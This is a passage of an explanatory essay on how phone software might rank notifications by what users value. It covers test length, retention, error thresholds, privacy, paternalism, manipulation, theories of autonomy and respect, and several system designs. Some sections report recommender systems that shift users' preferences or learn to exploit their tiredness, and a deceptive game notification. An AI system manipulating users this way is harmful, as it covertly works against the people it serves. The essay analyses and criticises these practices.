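Reversals like these are uncommon. Sigerson and colleagues cite an analysis of 200 tests at Netflix, in which the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. Microsoft's researchers looked for a test in which a significant result had later become significant in the opposite direction, and found none. Experts at the workshop thought published accounts exaggerate the problem, because a reversal makes a better story. But two months would have been too short for some of the cases in the table. The experts also agreed that reversals cluster in a few areas, including changes to the quality or relevance of what people see. An operator that switched from ranking notifications by clicks to ranking them by importance would be making such a change.

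A short test can give a badly wrong estimate of an effect's size, even when the effect's sign stays the same over time. According to the workshop, the effect of a ranking change on a social media platform's daily users takes about a month to reach half its final value. If the effect keeps closing half of the remaining gap each month, a two-week test would measure about 28% of the final effect, and a test as long as Twitter's would measure about 53%.

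Long-run retention, or whether people keep coming back over months or years, is a better proxy for what they want than clicks are. A click takes a second and is often impulsive, whereas staying with an app for a year involves many decisions to return, some of them made in calmer moments. A year also gives people time to find out that the videos weren't worth watching. In Kleinberg's model of the user with two selves, the reflective self can then act by refusing to visit. Retention therefore reflects some harms that a click-based measure would record as successes.

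Retention is still a proxy, and notifications make it a worse one. O'Brien and colleagues note that anyone who opens a Twitter notification counts as an active user that day, so an operator can raise retention in the short run by sending more notifications. One expert at Sigerson's workshop described how this goes wrong. A company finds that people who are active after seven days tend to be active after 60, and starts sending everyone a notification every seven days. The seven-day figure goes up, but it no longer predicts activity after 60 days, because people are now coming back in response to the notification.

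People also keep using apps that don't serve them well. Ana might keep an app she dislikes because her parents' committee uses it, and Ben might return to Instagram every few days while wishing he didn't. But the medicine app could do its job perfectly without Ana opening it all year. Retention is an even weaker measure for the phone's maker, because hardly anyone would replace an iPhone for putting the wrong alert on top. Apple could probably rank notifications badly for years and lose very few customers over it.

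## The ethics of acting on values inferred from behaviour

Any behavioural measure, from a single click to years of using the same app, can misrepresent what Ana values. Operators still act on such measures, and there is a good case for letting them.

Asking users what they value takes up their time and interrupts them. The people in Pielot's Spanish study received a median of 56 notifications a day. If Ana's phone asked her about each one and she took five seconds to answer, she would spend almost five minutes a day answering. She could write rules in advance, but only a few percent of people use the ranking controls that platforms give them.

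An operator that declines to infer anything about Ana still has to put her notifications in some order. A seemingly neutral rule such as newest first leaves that order to the senders, because the top place goes to whichever app sent something last. If the video app sends a suggestion every half hour, a fraud alert will stay on top for thirty minutes at most.

People also infer each other's values all the time. A good secretary would put a call from the hospital through to Ana during a meeting without being told to, and she would think less of him if he waited for instructions. But the secretary works for Ana, has known her for years and can explain himself when she asks. Most objections to automated inference start from one of these differences between a secretary and software.

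### What a mistake costs

Whether to act on a guess depends on what happens if the guess is wrong. *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel, 1999) applies this principle to email at Microsoft, using a rule that compares the harm of interrupting someone now with the harm of letting a message wait until they would have looked anyway.

Suppose an email arrives for Ana, and the software estimates a 70% chance that she is in a meeting, where she would lose 10 units if alerted, and a 30% chance that she is browsing, where she would lose 1. The expected loss from interrupting her is 7 + 0.3 = 7.3 units. The software also estimates a 20% chance that the email is urgent, in which case she loses 2 units for every minute she doesn't read it, and an 80% chance that it is routine, in which case she loses 0.05. The expected loss from waiting is 0.44 units a minute. If she would next check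 her email in half an hour, she would lose 13.2 units by waiting, so the software should alert her. If she checks every ten minutes, she would lose at most 4.4, so it should not.

Horvitz and colleagues sorted sample messages by hand into classes of urgency and assessed how quickly a delay would become harmful in each class, rather than inferring this from clicks. The software learned only to recognise the classes, from clues such as whether the sender had written to one person or a mailing list. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.9 with ratings of 200 emails, but one of the researchers supplied all those ratings, so the figure is weak evidence that the estimates would match other people's ratings.

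A simpler version of the rule makes the value judgement easier to see. Let *C* be the cost of a needless interruption, *L* the cost of missing something important, and *p* the probability that a notification is important. An alert is needless with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*C*. The expected cost of silence is *pL*. The phone should therefore make a sound when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which is the same as:

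*p* > *C*/(*C* + *L*)

If *C* is 1 and *L* is 50, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. If *L* is 4, it is 1/5, or 20%. This version counts *C* only when the notification turns out to be unimportant. The original rule counts *C* for every interruption, so its threshold is *C*/*L*, which is 2% when *L* is 50 and 25% when *L* is 4.

Now suppose that Ana and Ben use the same bank, and that 5% of its alerts matter. Ana keeps her savings there, so for her *L* is 50. Ben keeps very little in his account and reads everything in the evening, so for him it is 4. Over 1,000 alerts, 50 are important and 950 are not:

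| | Cost of a sound for every alert | Cost of silence for every alert | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (*L* = 50) | 950 | 2,500 | Sound |
| Ben (*L* = 4) | 950 | 200 | Silence |

The two could have identical click records. Even if clicks tracked importance perfectly, the operator could learn only the 5% from the record. Choosing between 50 and 4 requires a judgement about how bad one outcome is compared with another, and better prediction will not supply that judgement.

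Behaviour can sometimes put limits on how much worse a user thinks it is to miss an important alert than to get a false alarm. If Ana knows that only one alert in 20 matters and still deliberately leaves the sound on, she must think that missing an important one is at least 19 times as bad as a false alarm. But that inference holds only if the choice is deliberate, and people leave most settings alone for other reasons.

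### Who should set the ratio

An app's operator is badly placed to decide how much each error should count, because it gains from some of them. When the video app interrupts Ana needlessly, she loses her concentration, but the company may gain a visit. Suppose she counts a needless interruption as 1 and a missed good video as 4, so her threshold is 20%. Her irritation affects the company only when she acts on it, so the company counts a needless interruption as 0.1. If it also counts a missed good video as 4, its threshold is about 2.4%. It will then interrupt her with every suggestion that has between a 2.4% and a 20% chance of being worth it, all of which are mistakes by her standard. If an average visit earns the company more than her irritation costs it, the company has no reason to hold back any suggestion.

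Companies have some reason to care about Ana's irritation, since she can turn the notifications off. Twitter's engineers included that kind of later harm in their model, although sending every notification up to a raised limit still brought in the most daily users. The phone's maker has a weaker conflict of interest, because it usually earns nothing when Ana opens another company's video app. Google is a partial exception because it owns both Android and YouTube.

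No single figure would suit everyone anyway. *Intelligent Notification Systems* (2017), a research survey, describes a study in which some people didn't mind interruptions at work while others found them significantly disruptive. The study's researchers concluded that models of interruption should be personal.

This suggests that Ana should set the ratio. She would struggle to say what *L* is, but she could say how many false alarms she would put up with to avoid missing one real fraud, and that number is *L*/*C*. Her answer would probably be unstable, as people's prices for coffee mugs are. She might say 10 at breakfast and 50 after reading about a scam. Those answers give thresholds of about 9% and 2%, so they lead to different decisions only for notifications whose probability falls between the two. A phone maker could reasonably supply a starting figure for fraud or medicine, where most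 people would accept many false alarms, and let her change it.

Silencing a message can also harm people other than the user. If the phone silences a message from Ana's sister at the hospital, her sister waits alone. Ana might care a lot about that, but a ratio she set while thinking only of her own convenience would not include it.

### People like Ana

With a threshold of 2%, the software needs predictions accurate enough to distinguish a 1% chance from a 3% chance, or 10 important alerts in 1,000 from 30. If Ana's bank sends her two alerts a week, she will take almost ten years to receive 1,000. No operator can learn such probabilities from her data alone, so it has to estimate them using data from people who resemble her.

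Suppose that 90% of people with a record like Ana's don't care about messages from school committees, and the phone silences these messages for all of them. The phone is right about nine people in ten, which looks good in a test, but the same 10% miss messages they care about every week, including Ana, who promised to read them.

Forbidding such generalisations would be too strict. A new secretary also begins with assumptions about what people in Ana's job want, and starting from nothing would produce more mistakes. But Ana can fairly expect evidence about her to replace evidence about the group, and how fast this happens depends on the kind of evidence. The group figure gives a 10% chance that she values the messages. If people click 40% of the notifications they value and 20% of the rest, as in the earlier example, one click raises the chance to only 18%, and four clicks in a row raise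 it to 64%. If the phone instead had a "this matters to me" button, which people pressed for 80% of the messages they value and 5% of the others, a single press would raise the chance from 10% to 64%.

The phone may have to hear from Ana before it hides anything, though, since she can't click a message that she never sees.

### Conclusions she never approved

Even if a system predicts Ana's habits accurately, she has not decided that it should act on them. PrefMiner's users refused more than two in five of the rules it inferred from how they dismissed notifications. An app that applied such rules without asking would have imposed the refused ones on them.

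But if an operator needed Ana's approval for every inference, she would be back to answering questions all day. The secretary puts the call through without asking first, and if she frowns, he learns from it. This works because she notices the mistake immediately and it does her little harm.

A user can object when her phone wrongly puts a parcel update at the top of her notifications, because she sees it there, but if the phone wrongly hides a recall notice for her tablets, she may never find out. An operator therefore has a much better case for promoting notifications without permission than for hiding them. The distinction isn't perfectly clean, because space at the top of the list is limited and promoting enough parcel updates will bury the recall notice too.

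### What the inference gives away

The phone can't infer that Ana cares about her medicine without also inferring that she takes some. Inferring her other values can reveal equally private facts. Daily prayer reminders suggest a religion, and messages from a clinic may suggest a pregnancy she hasn't told anyone about.

Even though the phone already has the notifications, ranking them can produce new information about the user. A stored conclusion that she is ill can last for years after she swipes away a reminder, and can serve purposes that have nothing to do with reminders. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) cites a 2017 newspaper report on internal Facebook documents, which allegedly described how the company could tell from teenagers' activity when they felt "stressed", "anxious" or "useless". Facebook said that it had never used this to target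 advertisements, but didn't deny that it could.

Often the operator doesn't need the sensitive conclusion. A rule that puts reminders Ana set up herself above suggestions from companies would raise the medicine reminder without any inference about her health. Software could also rank notifications on the phone and delete what it infers. Neither measure helps with the recall notice from a new pharmacy app, which the software can identify as important only if it has information about which medicines she takes. Ana has to give up either some privacy or some help, and it isn't obvious that an operator should make that choice for her.

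### Wants that the system helped to create

So far the operator has been trying to find out what Ana wants, but it could also satisfy her very well by first changing what she wants.

Carroll and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, simulated users whose preferences moved in response to what a recommender showed them. They compared an ordinary system, which tried to maximise engagement over time, with one that paid a penalty for shifting people's preferences. Then they scored both systems' recommendations by three sets of preferences:

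| Preferences used for scoring | Ordinary system | System with a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Those the user had after the system's influence | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Those the user started with | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those the user would have had with random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The ordinary system did better only when judged by the preferences it had helped to produce. Its recommendations had slightly negative value when judged by the user's original preferences. An operator that measured satisfaction during use would have seen the 7.49 and chosen the ordinary system. The users were simulated, and the researchers decided how their preferences would change, so the results show that this can happen and how to detect it, but not how much any real system changes people.

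Carroll and colleagues' later paper, *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), sets out the general problem. The usual mathematical model of a decision-making system has one reward function, which scores each step by how much the person wants it. Carroll and colleagues replace it with a family of reward functions, one for each set of wants the person might come to have, and let the system's actions affect which one applies. Ana might then give an evening of videos 2 out of 10 in January and 9 in December, after a year of suggestions. They show that in such cases, existing methods for aligning AI with people's wants may systematically reward questionable influence.

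The model doesn't determine whose score should count. Always using January Ana's score would be a mistake, because people change for good reasons. If Ana joins a choir after a friend's invitation and comes to love it, nobody should hold her to what she wanted before. Her sister and the books she reads influence her too, but the videos are more troubling because the company profits from the change and she might reject it if she saw how it came about. Asking January Ana and December Ana what they think of the whole process would help, but they could disagree about that as well.

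This complicates the case for judging a system by long-run retention. A system trained only to predict Ana's next click is not rewarded for changing what she will want next year, although it may do so by accident. If engineers train it to keep her as a user for a year, one way it can succeed is by changing what she wants so that she is more likely to stay.

### Correcting Ana's habits for her own good

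But trying to protect Ana from such influence could mean treating her rather like a child, for example if her phone hides video suggestions at night because she "really" wants to sleep.

Sunstein and Thaler (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*, offer the best-known defence of this kind of help. They argue that people's preferences are often ill-formed and that defaults, framing and starting points inevitably influence their choices. They conclude that a form of paternalism is unavoidable, and that institutions should steer people towards what is good for them while leaving them free to choose otherwise. The argument fits a phone well, because some notification has to be on top, Ana will probably deal with it first, and she can always scroll down.

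Critics reject both halves of this. An essay in Cato Unbound, an online magazine, argues that mild measures make stricter ones look moderate. It gives the example of the smoking ban on aeroplanes, which once seemed a reasonable compromise and later became the lenient position. Similarly, a phone maker could silence the videos after eleven, then hide them, then make Ana wait a minute before the app opens. The essay also objects that calling paternalism inevitable is itself a framing that encourages people to stop looking for alternatives.

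The second criticism is the better one here. Any order of the list will influence Ana, but an operator doesn't have to choose the order by its own view of what is good for her. It could put the newest notifications first or follow her instructions, and neither would be paternalistic in any ordinary sense. The slippery slope argument is harder to assess, since such progressions sometimes stop partway, but an off switch gives little protection if few people ever find it.

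It also matters whose standard the operator uses when it overrides a user's habit. Ana swipes away her medicine reminder every morning, but a phone that keeps it on top is helping her do what she has already decided to do. Silencing notifications for comedy videos is less clearly justified. If she has told the phone that she wants to be asleep by midnight, silencing them serves her own aim. If the operator has only noticed that she watches late and looks tired in her morning data, it is acting on its own view of what is good for her, and she may think half an hour of comedy is worth being tired the next day.

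### Serving a value and exploiting it

An operator that understands what Ana cares about can use this knowledge to help her or to get something out of her. Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware by trying to understand what was affecting them.

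Susser and colleagues distinguish manipulation from persuasion, which offers reasons that a person can weigh, and from coercion, which openly removes their other options. They count deception as a kind of manipulation because it works by planting a false belief. Among nudges, they don't regard nutrition labels as manipulative, but think that placing healthy food at eye level plausibly is, since it works through a bias that the customer doesn't notice. They add that a manipulative measure may still be justified if it does enough good.

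Ana's notifications could fall into any of these groups:

| What the operator does | Can Ana easily see what is influencing her? | Does it exploit a weakness? | Is it manipulation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puts the fraud alert first, with a label that gives the reason | Yes | No | No |
| Quietly puts the medicine reminder first, because people deal with whatever is on top | No | Yes | Plausibly, though it may be justified |
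| Times a video suggestion for eleven at night, because she rarely resists when tired | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tells her falsely that her sister has sent a video | No | Yes, by planting a false belief | Yes, by deception |

One way to tell the cases apart is to imagine telling Ana the reason for each. "This is first because you sometimes forget it on busy mornings" would probably not bother her, and the reminder would work just as well. "We sent this at eleven because you are bad at saying no then" would make her feel used, and she would be more careful the next night.

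Learning systems make it hard to apply the requirement that manipulation be intentional. A model trained on clicks could learn that late suggestions work on Ana without anyone at the company knowing. The engineers meant to raise clicks, not to exploit her tiredness. On a strict reading they haven't manipulated her, although the effect on her evening is the same as if they had meant to. This excuse gets weaker once someone at the company sees when the extra clicks arrive. If the company then leaves the timing as it is, it is choosing to exploit tired people.

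Susser and colleagues think the deeper harm of manipulation is to autonomy, a person's capacity to decide for themselves how to live. Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, reply that someone can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so a loss of autonomy has to be shown separately. If a messaging app plays on Ana's guilt to make her ring her sister, which she had already firmly decided to do that evening, the app has manipulated her, but she has acted on her own values. Their view seems right, and it means an operator can't defend a manipulative notification just by pointing out that it led to something the user wanted.

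An accurate inference can even make manipulation easier. If a games company correctly infers that Ana values being reachable for her family, it can get her to open its app by sending the notification "Someone close to you is waiting" when her cousin has an unfinished round of a word game.

The law covers only part of this. The EU's Digital Services Act already forbids online platforms to manipulate users through interface design, though with gaps. A proposal that the European Commission published in November 2026 would extend that ban to every business that deals with consumers through an online interface, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Legal 500's *Dark Patterns, Free Trials And Cancel Buttons* (2026) explains that the proposal would also let adults switch off notifications unconnected to their own activity, which would probably cover Ana's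 video suggestions but not her medicine reminders. The proposal isn't law yet, and some members of the European Parliament complain in The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* that an off switch puts all the responsibility on the user. Its new limits on profiling apply to advertising and prices, so they wouldn't stop an operator from ranking notifications by an illness it had inferred, although data-protection law might. Under the existing act, the Commission has preliminarily found that notifications are among the addictive features of TikTok, Facebook and Instagram. TRT World's *EU asks TikTok to change 'addictive design', Snapchat next on radar* reported the TikTok finding in February, along with the company's denial, and Fakti's *EU proposes measures to tackle dependence on social media* reports the findings on Facebook and Instagram. In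 the United States, states have sued TikTok over addictive design, as Computer Weekly's *European Commission* notes, and the Massachusetts case against Meta, which is partly about notifications, has not gone to trial.

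## When a system treats its user as an agent with goals of their own

Whoever wrote "Someone close to you is waiting" knew what Ana cares about, worked out what she would believe on reading it, and correctly predicted that she would open the app. In one sense, that is treating her as an agent with goals of her own, but it is hardly respectful. An operator can accurately predict what Ana will do for her own reasons without giving those reasons any weight.

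### Predicting an agent

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three ways to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, you use its physical makeup and the laws of physics. From the design stance, you assume it will do what it was designed to do, which is how most people predict an alarm clock. From the intentional stance, you treat it as a rational agent. You work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, then predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Dennett thinks this works for people almost all the time, and also for chess computers and even clams.

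A click model predicts clicks from facts such as the time of day. It doesn't need the intentional stance, and the same mathematics could be used to predict the weather. Software that reasons about beliefs and goals could do better in new situations. If it assumes that Ana wants to stay well and believes her tablets are safe, it can infer that she would want to see a recall notice, even though she has never clicked on one.

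Dennett's method also provides the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann said an observer needs, given their proof that any set of wants can fit a person's behaviour. His basic rule is to attribute to people the desires they ought to have, such as survival, comfort and freedom from pain, and to require a special story before attributing a harmful desire. This rules out the idea that Ana wants to be ill. But the rule gives everyone much the same basic desires, so it wouldn't reveal that Ana cares about her parents' committee. Dennett thinks we could hardly attribute very specific desires to people who couldn't state them, such as the desire for a two-egg mushroom omelette with French bread and lightly chilled white Burgundy.

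The intentional stance doesn't require goodwill. Dennett notes that people can use it to design better animal traps, by considering what the animal believes and wants to avoid. The game notification works the same way, and a more accurate model of Ana's goals would only make it more effective.

### Respecting an agent

Kant's rule against treating people merely as means addresses what is missing. Korsgaard (1986), in *The Right to Lie*, explains the rule through his example of someone who borrows money with a false promise to repay it. The lender can't assent to this, whether or not she would mind, because she doesn't know what the borrower is really proposing. If she sees through the promise and hands over the money anyway, she is giving it away, not lending it as the borrower asked.

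Korsgaard concludes that a person can assent only if they know what is going on and have some power over it. An action that depends on the person's ignorance or powerlessness treats them merely as a means. In deception, the victim's reason is "worked, like a machine".

Ana's medicine reminder passes this test because it would work just as well if she knew why it appeared and could switch it off. The game notification fails because it depends on her not knowing that her cousin has merely left a word game unfinished. An honest notification can also fail if she can't stop it.

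The test may be too strict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means* describes lost hikers who secretly follow a stranger down a mountain because he knows the way. He cannot choose whether to help them, but it seems harsh to say they treat him merely as a means. One proposed amendment would count such cases only when the person has a right to make the choice. An operator is somewhat like the hikers when it combines Ana's clicks with a million other people's to learn how often parcel updates matter. The encyclopedia leaves open whether using information about someone's social media activity counts as using the person at all. The case against the operator is much clearer when it uses what it has learned to get around Ana's judgement.

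Onora O'Neill proposes a similar test. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Treating Persons as Means*, she suggests that for Kant, we use someone merely as a means when we act on a maxim, or principle of action, to which that person cannot consent. In her essay *Between consenting adults* (2012), she warns that people praise the ideal of treating others as persons but agree little on what it requires.

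Avoiding wrongful use is also only part of that ideal. In Kant's view, we should make other people's ends our own as far as possible. Korsgaard (1992), in *Creating the Kingdom of Ends*, adds that while we pursue another person's ends out of love, we must remember out of respect that she determines what they are. A phone maker that promotes Ana's health because it has decided health should come first may be helping her, but it ignores that her ends are hers to determine.

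Strawson (1963), in *Freedom and Resentment*, starts from how people feel about one another. If someone treads on your hand by accident, it may hurt as much as if they did it out of contempt, but you will resent only the contempt. Resentment, gratitude and forgiveness belong to what is now called the participant attitude, which we take towards people we deal with as responsible adults. When we take the objective attitude, we see a person as someone to be "managed or handled or cured or trained". Strawson writes that you can negotiate with someone you see this way, but you can't reason with them.

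Suppose Ana asks for fewer comedy videos and then watches two that evening. An engineer with the objective attitude would treat the request and the viewing as data, and ask which better predicts what she will do tomorrow. Someone with the participant attitude would assume she meant the request and treat the two videos as a lapse she might be able to explain.

Strawson allows that we can take the objective attitude even towards ordinary adults, for example as an aid to policy. An operator with millions of users could hardly test for harm without it. The attitude becomes disrespectful when Ana has no way to get any other kind of response. Strawson's contrast between the objective and participant attitudes isn't precise enough to settle every case, and Beglin (2024), in *The Participant Attitude and the Moral Psychology of Responsibility*, notes wide agreement that Strawson's account of the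 participant attitude is at best incomplete.

### Whether software can treat anyone in any way

These ideas were developed for relations between people. Ranking software can't feel goodwill or contempt, and Ana can't usefully resent it. A tree hasn't failed to respect her if its branch falls on her head, so why would software have failed to respect her if it sorts a list badly?

The objection is right about software, but people also act through the things they build. A landlord who fits a lock only he can open is treating his tenant in a certain way, even while the landlord is asleep. If Ana's phone hides messages and gives her no way to find out, the operator is treating her the same way. So when we say that a system treats its user as an agent, we are making a claim about what its operator has built and how the operator runs it.

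People chose what the model would maximise and whether Ana's objections could change its behaviour, and they are responsible for those choices even when the model learns something nobody intended.

Korsgaard's test is useful here because an outsider can check whether a notification depends on Ana's ignorance and whether she can stop it, without knowing how anyone at the company feels. A company could pass even if every employee were indifferent to her. Passing the test is less than friendship, but it is probably as much as she can reasonably ask of a company.

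### Three accounts of autonomy

What Ana can ask for also depends on what autonomy is. In *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence*, Prunkl (2023) distinguishes two parts of it, authenticity and agency. Authenticity means a person's values and reasons are her own, rather than products of manipulation or distortion. Agency means she can act on them, which requires meaningful options. Philosophers disagree about what else autonomy involves, and their accounts would require different things of a notification system.

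On the simplest account, Ana is autonomous if she has real choices and nobody forces or deceives her. Ranking by clicks is then acceptable if the operator is honest about it and lets her switch to newest first or leave. This account has the big advantage that nobody has to judge whether her wants are truly hers. But if she can escape the video suggestions only by deleting the app her sister uses to reach her, she can technically leave but will probably put up with the videos.

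Other accounts add a requirement about reflection. Gerald Dworkin, like Frankfurt, at first held that people are autonomous only if they identify with the desires that move them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, he later dropped this requirement and held that autonomy involves the capacity to ask whether one identifies with them. John Christman's test, as Prunkl describes it, is whether the person would feel alienated from a desire or decision if she reflected on it critically.

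The difference matters for a phone that works in secret. It could pass Christman's test as long as Ana wouldn't feel alienated from her choices if she thought about them, even if she never does. Dworkin's version more strongly supports showing her what the phone is doing, because that helps her raise the question for herself. Prunkl concludes from Christman's test that observing users' behaviour is not enough to tell whether a system manipulates them, so someone has to ask whether they endorse their decisions after a chance to reflect. An operator could show volunteers which notifications they followed last month and ask how they feel about the results.

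Even a calm endorsement can mislead, because people adapt their preferences to the options they have. If Ana's phone hides local news for a year, she may come to think that local news doesn't interest her. Her reflection would be weak evidence of what she values if she didn't know that the phone had been hiding it.

Relational accounts cover the power and dependence around a person as well as the person herself. In the encyclopedia's notes on autonomy, Christman (2025) cites Anderson's idea of a social "scaffolding" for autonomy, which includes technology and the built environment as well as other people. Suppose Ana set up her elderly mother's phone and keeps the passcode. Her mother likes every setting, and Ana would change any of them if asked. On the other accounts there may be little to criticise, but a relational account highlights that her mother has to ask. Most people depend in a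 similar way on their phone's maker, which is much harder to ask than a daughter.

### Five conditions and their limits

For a system that ranks notifications by what it takes Ana to care about, these ideas suggest five conditions:

- The system represents her goals separately from predictions of her behaviour and from the operator's aims.
- A goal she has stated overrides one the system has inferred.
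- She can see, contest and revise what it infers.
- It influences her through reasons.
- She can act against her past habits and be believed.

*Bonsai* (2025), a system that builds social media feeds from what users say they want, shows why it matters to keep goals separate. Bonsai uses a language model to score how well each post fits the user's wishes, then combines this score with scores for engagement and recency using a weighted Borda count, a voting method that awards points by position in each ranking.

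The table applies an equally weighted Borda count to Ana's notifications. First place in a ranking earns 3 points and last place earns none. The order of arrival is invented.

| Notification | Her stated order | Click order | Newest first | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message from her sister | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Suggested video | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Bank fraud alert | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Medicine reminder | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

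The result is the click order, even though Ana's wishes counted for a third of the votes. Her own order would win only if her wishes counted more than four times as much as each of the other rankings. A mixture like this may be reasonable for a feed, where she can scroll past a poor choice. But if the system stored only the totals, nobody could tell whether her goals had been misunderstood or outvoted.

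The condition would be too demanding for simple systems. An alarm clock doesn't represent Ana's goals, yet using one doesn't wrong her. The condition matters once an operator claims to act on what she cares about. Reflective accounts then support it, because Ana can't easily consider whether she endorses a goal hidden in a click score. Relational accounts put more weight on keeping the operator's aims out. The free-choice account requires neither, as long as she knows what she is choosing.

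If Ana says that health reminders matter and the phone infers from its log that they don't, it should go by what she says. This is close to a basic requirement of the free-choice account, since overruling her would take the choice away. But suppose she tells the phone to silence her sister after an argument, and at midnight her sister writes that their father is in hospital. Following the instruction would be a mistake. Ana has also said that her family should always be able to reach her, so the phone could let the message through on that basis and explain why. If her two instructions conflict and there is time, it should ask her.

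Under reflective accounts, an order made in anger has less authority. Relational accounts raise the separate problem of control by other people. If a controlling partner makes Ana tell her phone to put his messages first, she gives the instruction herself, but obeying it may increase his control over her. Software can rarely detect this, so it should at least let her change the instruction privately.

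*Seeing and correcting inferences.* *PILOT* (2025), another system for controlling feeds, stores the user's preferences and records where each one came from, whether a reaction to a post, the user's own editing, or a language model's proposal that the user accepted. Users can pause, edit or remove an entry, or return the whole store to an earlier state. The ranking and the explanations both use this store, so a correction changes both. Kuaishou's texts, which were presented as explanations but written by a model trained on old notifications, were not connected to the ranking in this way.

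Korsgaard's requirements of knowledge and power both support this condition, as do Dworkin's account and relational accounts. The free-choice account requires less, perhaps only an honest description and an off switch. A visible list can still do harm. If Ana's phone displays "probably pregnant" as the reason for putting a clinic's message first, anyone who picks up the phone can read it. Few people would read 400 inferences, too, so the phone could lock the list and start with the entries that changed what she saw this week.

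*Influencing through reasons.* A label that reads "You asked not to miss this" gives Ana a reason she can accept or reject, but a suggestion timed for when she is tired does not. Agrawal points out that a notification's wording is only one stage in a chain of decisions, and that gains credited to "AI notifications" may come from better targeting or timing. The condition therefore has to cover the whole chain, because an honestly worded notification can still be sent at a moment that exploits the user.

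But Ana might ask the phone to wake her with an unpleasant noise, or to make the video app slow to open after eleven. Neither works by giving her a reason at the time, but she has chosen the method herself and can cancel it, so the condition should allow influences that she has authorised in advance. That exception would fit easily with reflective accounts. A free-choice account rules out force and deception but allows other pressures more readily. On a relational account, it would also matter whether an operator could change the arrangement without her.

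*Being believed.* Suppose the video app suggests one video a night to Ana, and she has been opening 40% of them. The software keeps sending suggestions as long as she has opened more than 20% of those from the last 90 nights. One evening she decides to stop, and she never opens another. If her earlier clicks were evenly spread, the software will keep sending suggestions for 45 nights, the period when her decision is hardest to keep.

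The operator could object that most people who make such decisions go back on them, so the software would be wrong to predict that Ana will keep to hers. One answer comes from Korsgaard, who argues that holding someone responsible is an attitude we adopt towards them rather than a belief about them. If a friend tells you she has given up smoking, you can think she will probably start again and still not offer her a cigarette. Ana's phone could likewise predict a 70% chance of a relapse and stop the suggestions anyway.

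This becomes dangerous if Ana has a high fever and tells the phone to cancel her medicine reminders. Strawson describes pleas such as "He wasn't himself", which lead us to suspend our usual attitudes for a time. A phone is poorly equipped to judge when that applies. It could ask her to confirm the change, and follow any arrangement she made beforehand, such as telling her sister if she misses three doses. The free-choice account supports believing her in most cases, and reflective accounts support it when she has thought the new decision through. On relational accounts, people also find it harder to change when everything around them is set up as if they won't.

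### Three designs for Ana's phone

We can now apply the conditions to three designs: a ranker trained on clicks, an on-phone classifier that rates each notification's importance from its text, and an assistant that Ana instructs in her own words.

| | Click ranker | Importance classifier | Assistant told her goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps her goals separate | No | No, it applies a general standard | Yes, if it doesn't mix them with clicks |
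| Puts stated goals first | Only through settings | Only through settings | Yes, if built to do so |
| Lets her correct inferences | Only by clicking differently | She can usually correct only the result | Yes, with a store like PILOT's |
| Influences through reasons | No | Mostly through position | It can cite what she said |
| Believes a change of habit | After many new clicks | It has no habits to hold against her | Yes, if her word outweighs the log |

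The click ranker does worst, even if its predictions are excellent. Adding an off switch would satisfy only part of the free-choice account.

The classifier does better than its column of answers suggests. It has no record of Ana watching comedy every night for three years, so that history won't count against her when she stops. It can recognise a fraud alert from the text without keeping a profile of her. But it has no way to take her reasons into account. If her only choices were to allow or silence the medicine app, she couldn't tell the classifier that, of her tablets, only the hay fever ones can wait.

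The assistant is the only system that could meet all five conditions, but letting people type their goals doesn't guarantee that it will. *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) describes an assistant that reads notifications and works out what to do about them. When an airline cancels a flight late at night, the assistant links the notification to the user's trip and the next day's meeting, looks up their preferences, compares alternatives and proposes a plan. It keeps a "profile memory" of what matters to the user, drawn from what they say and what it observes. A separate "feedback memory" records when and how it should intervene.

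Presenting a proposal is good because it leaves the decision to the user, but the profile is riskier. If the user stated "prefers morning flights", the assistant should normally follow it, but if the entry was inferred from three bookings made for a former job, it should be open to question. An assistant can treat these differently only if it records where each entry came from, as PILOT does.

Another question is how far an assistant may go beyond what its user has said. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) describes a system in which a language model interviews people about the feed they want. The model is instructed to keep asking until the answers are clear, complete and specific, unless the person declines to answer or wants to move on. The instructions for summarising the preferences forbid extrapolating beyond what the person explicitly said.

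That protects people from having goals invented for them, but it would also stop the assistant from applying Ana's concern for her health to a recall notice she had never thought of. In PILOT, a language model can propose a preference that takes effect once the user accepts it. A similar compromise would be for Ana's assistant to put the recall notice at the top immediately and ask whether she wants a lasting rule for such notices.

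PILOT also limits the language model to helping people express what they want, so it never scores or reorders posts. The ranker stays the same whichever controls people use, which lets the researchers compare the controls alone. Separating the language model from the ranker in this way would make mistakes on Ana's phone easier to trace. It could also make the assistant less flexible, because a fixed ranker might not prioritise "Call me when you can" on the day of her father's operation.

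These systems for feeds haven't shown that they can find the rare notification that matters, so giving an assistant complete control would be unwise. A sensible combination would follow Ana's instructions where she has given them and use the classifier elsewhere. It would use her clicks mainly to decide what to ask her, such as whether she still wants news alerts she hasn't opened since spring.

### The price of being asked

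If Ana spent 20 minutes on an initial interview and a minute a week on corrections, this arrangement would take her about 72 minutes in the first year. Answering a question about every notification would take 28 hours a year. But many people won't spend even an hour on their notification settings, and they should still get a decent ranking instead of being left with the defaults.

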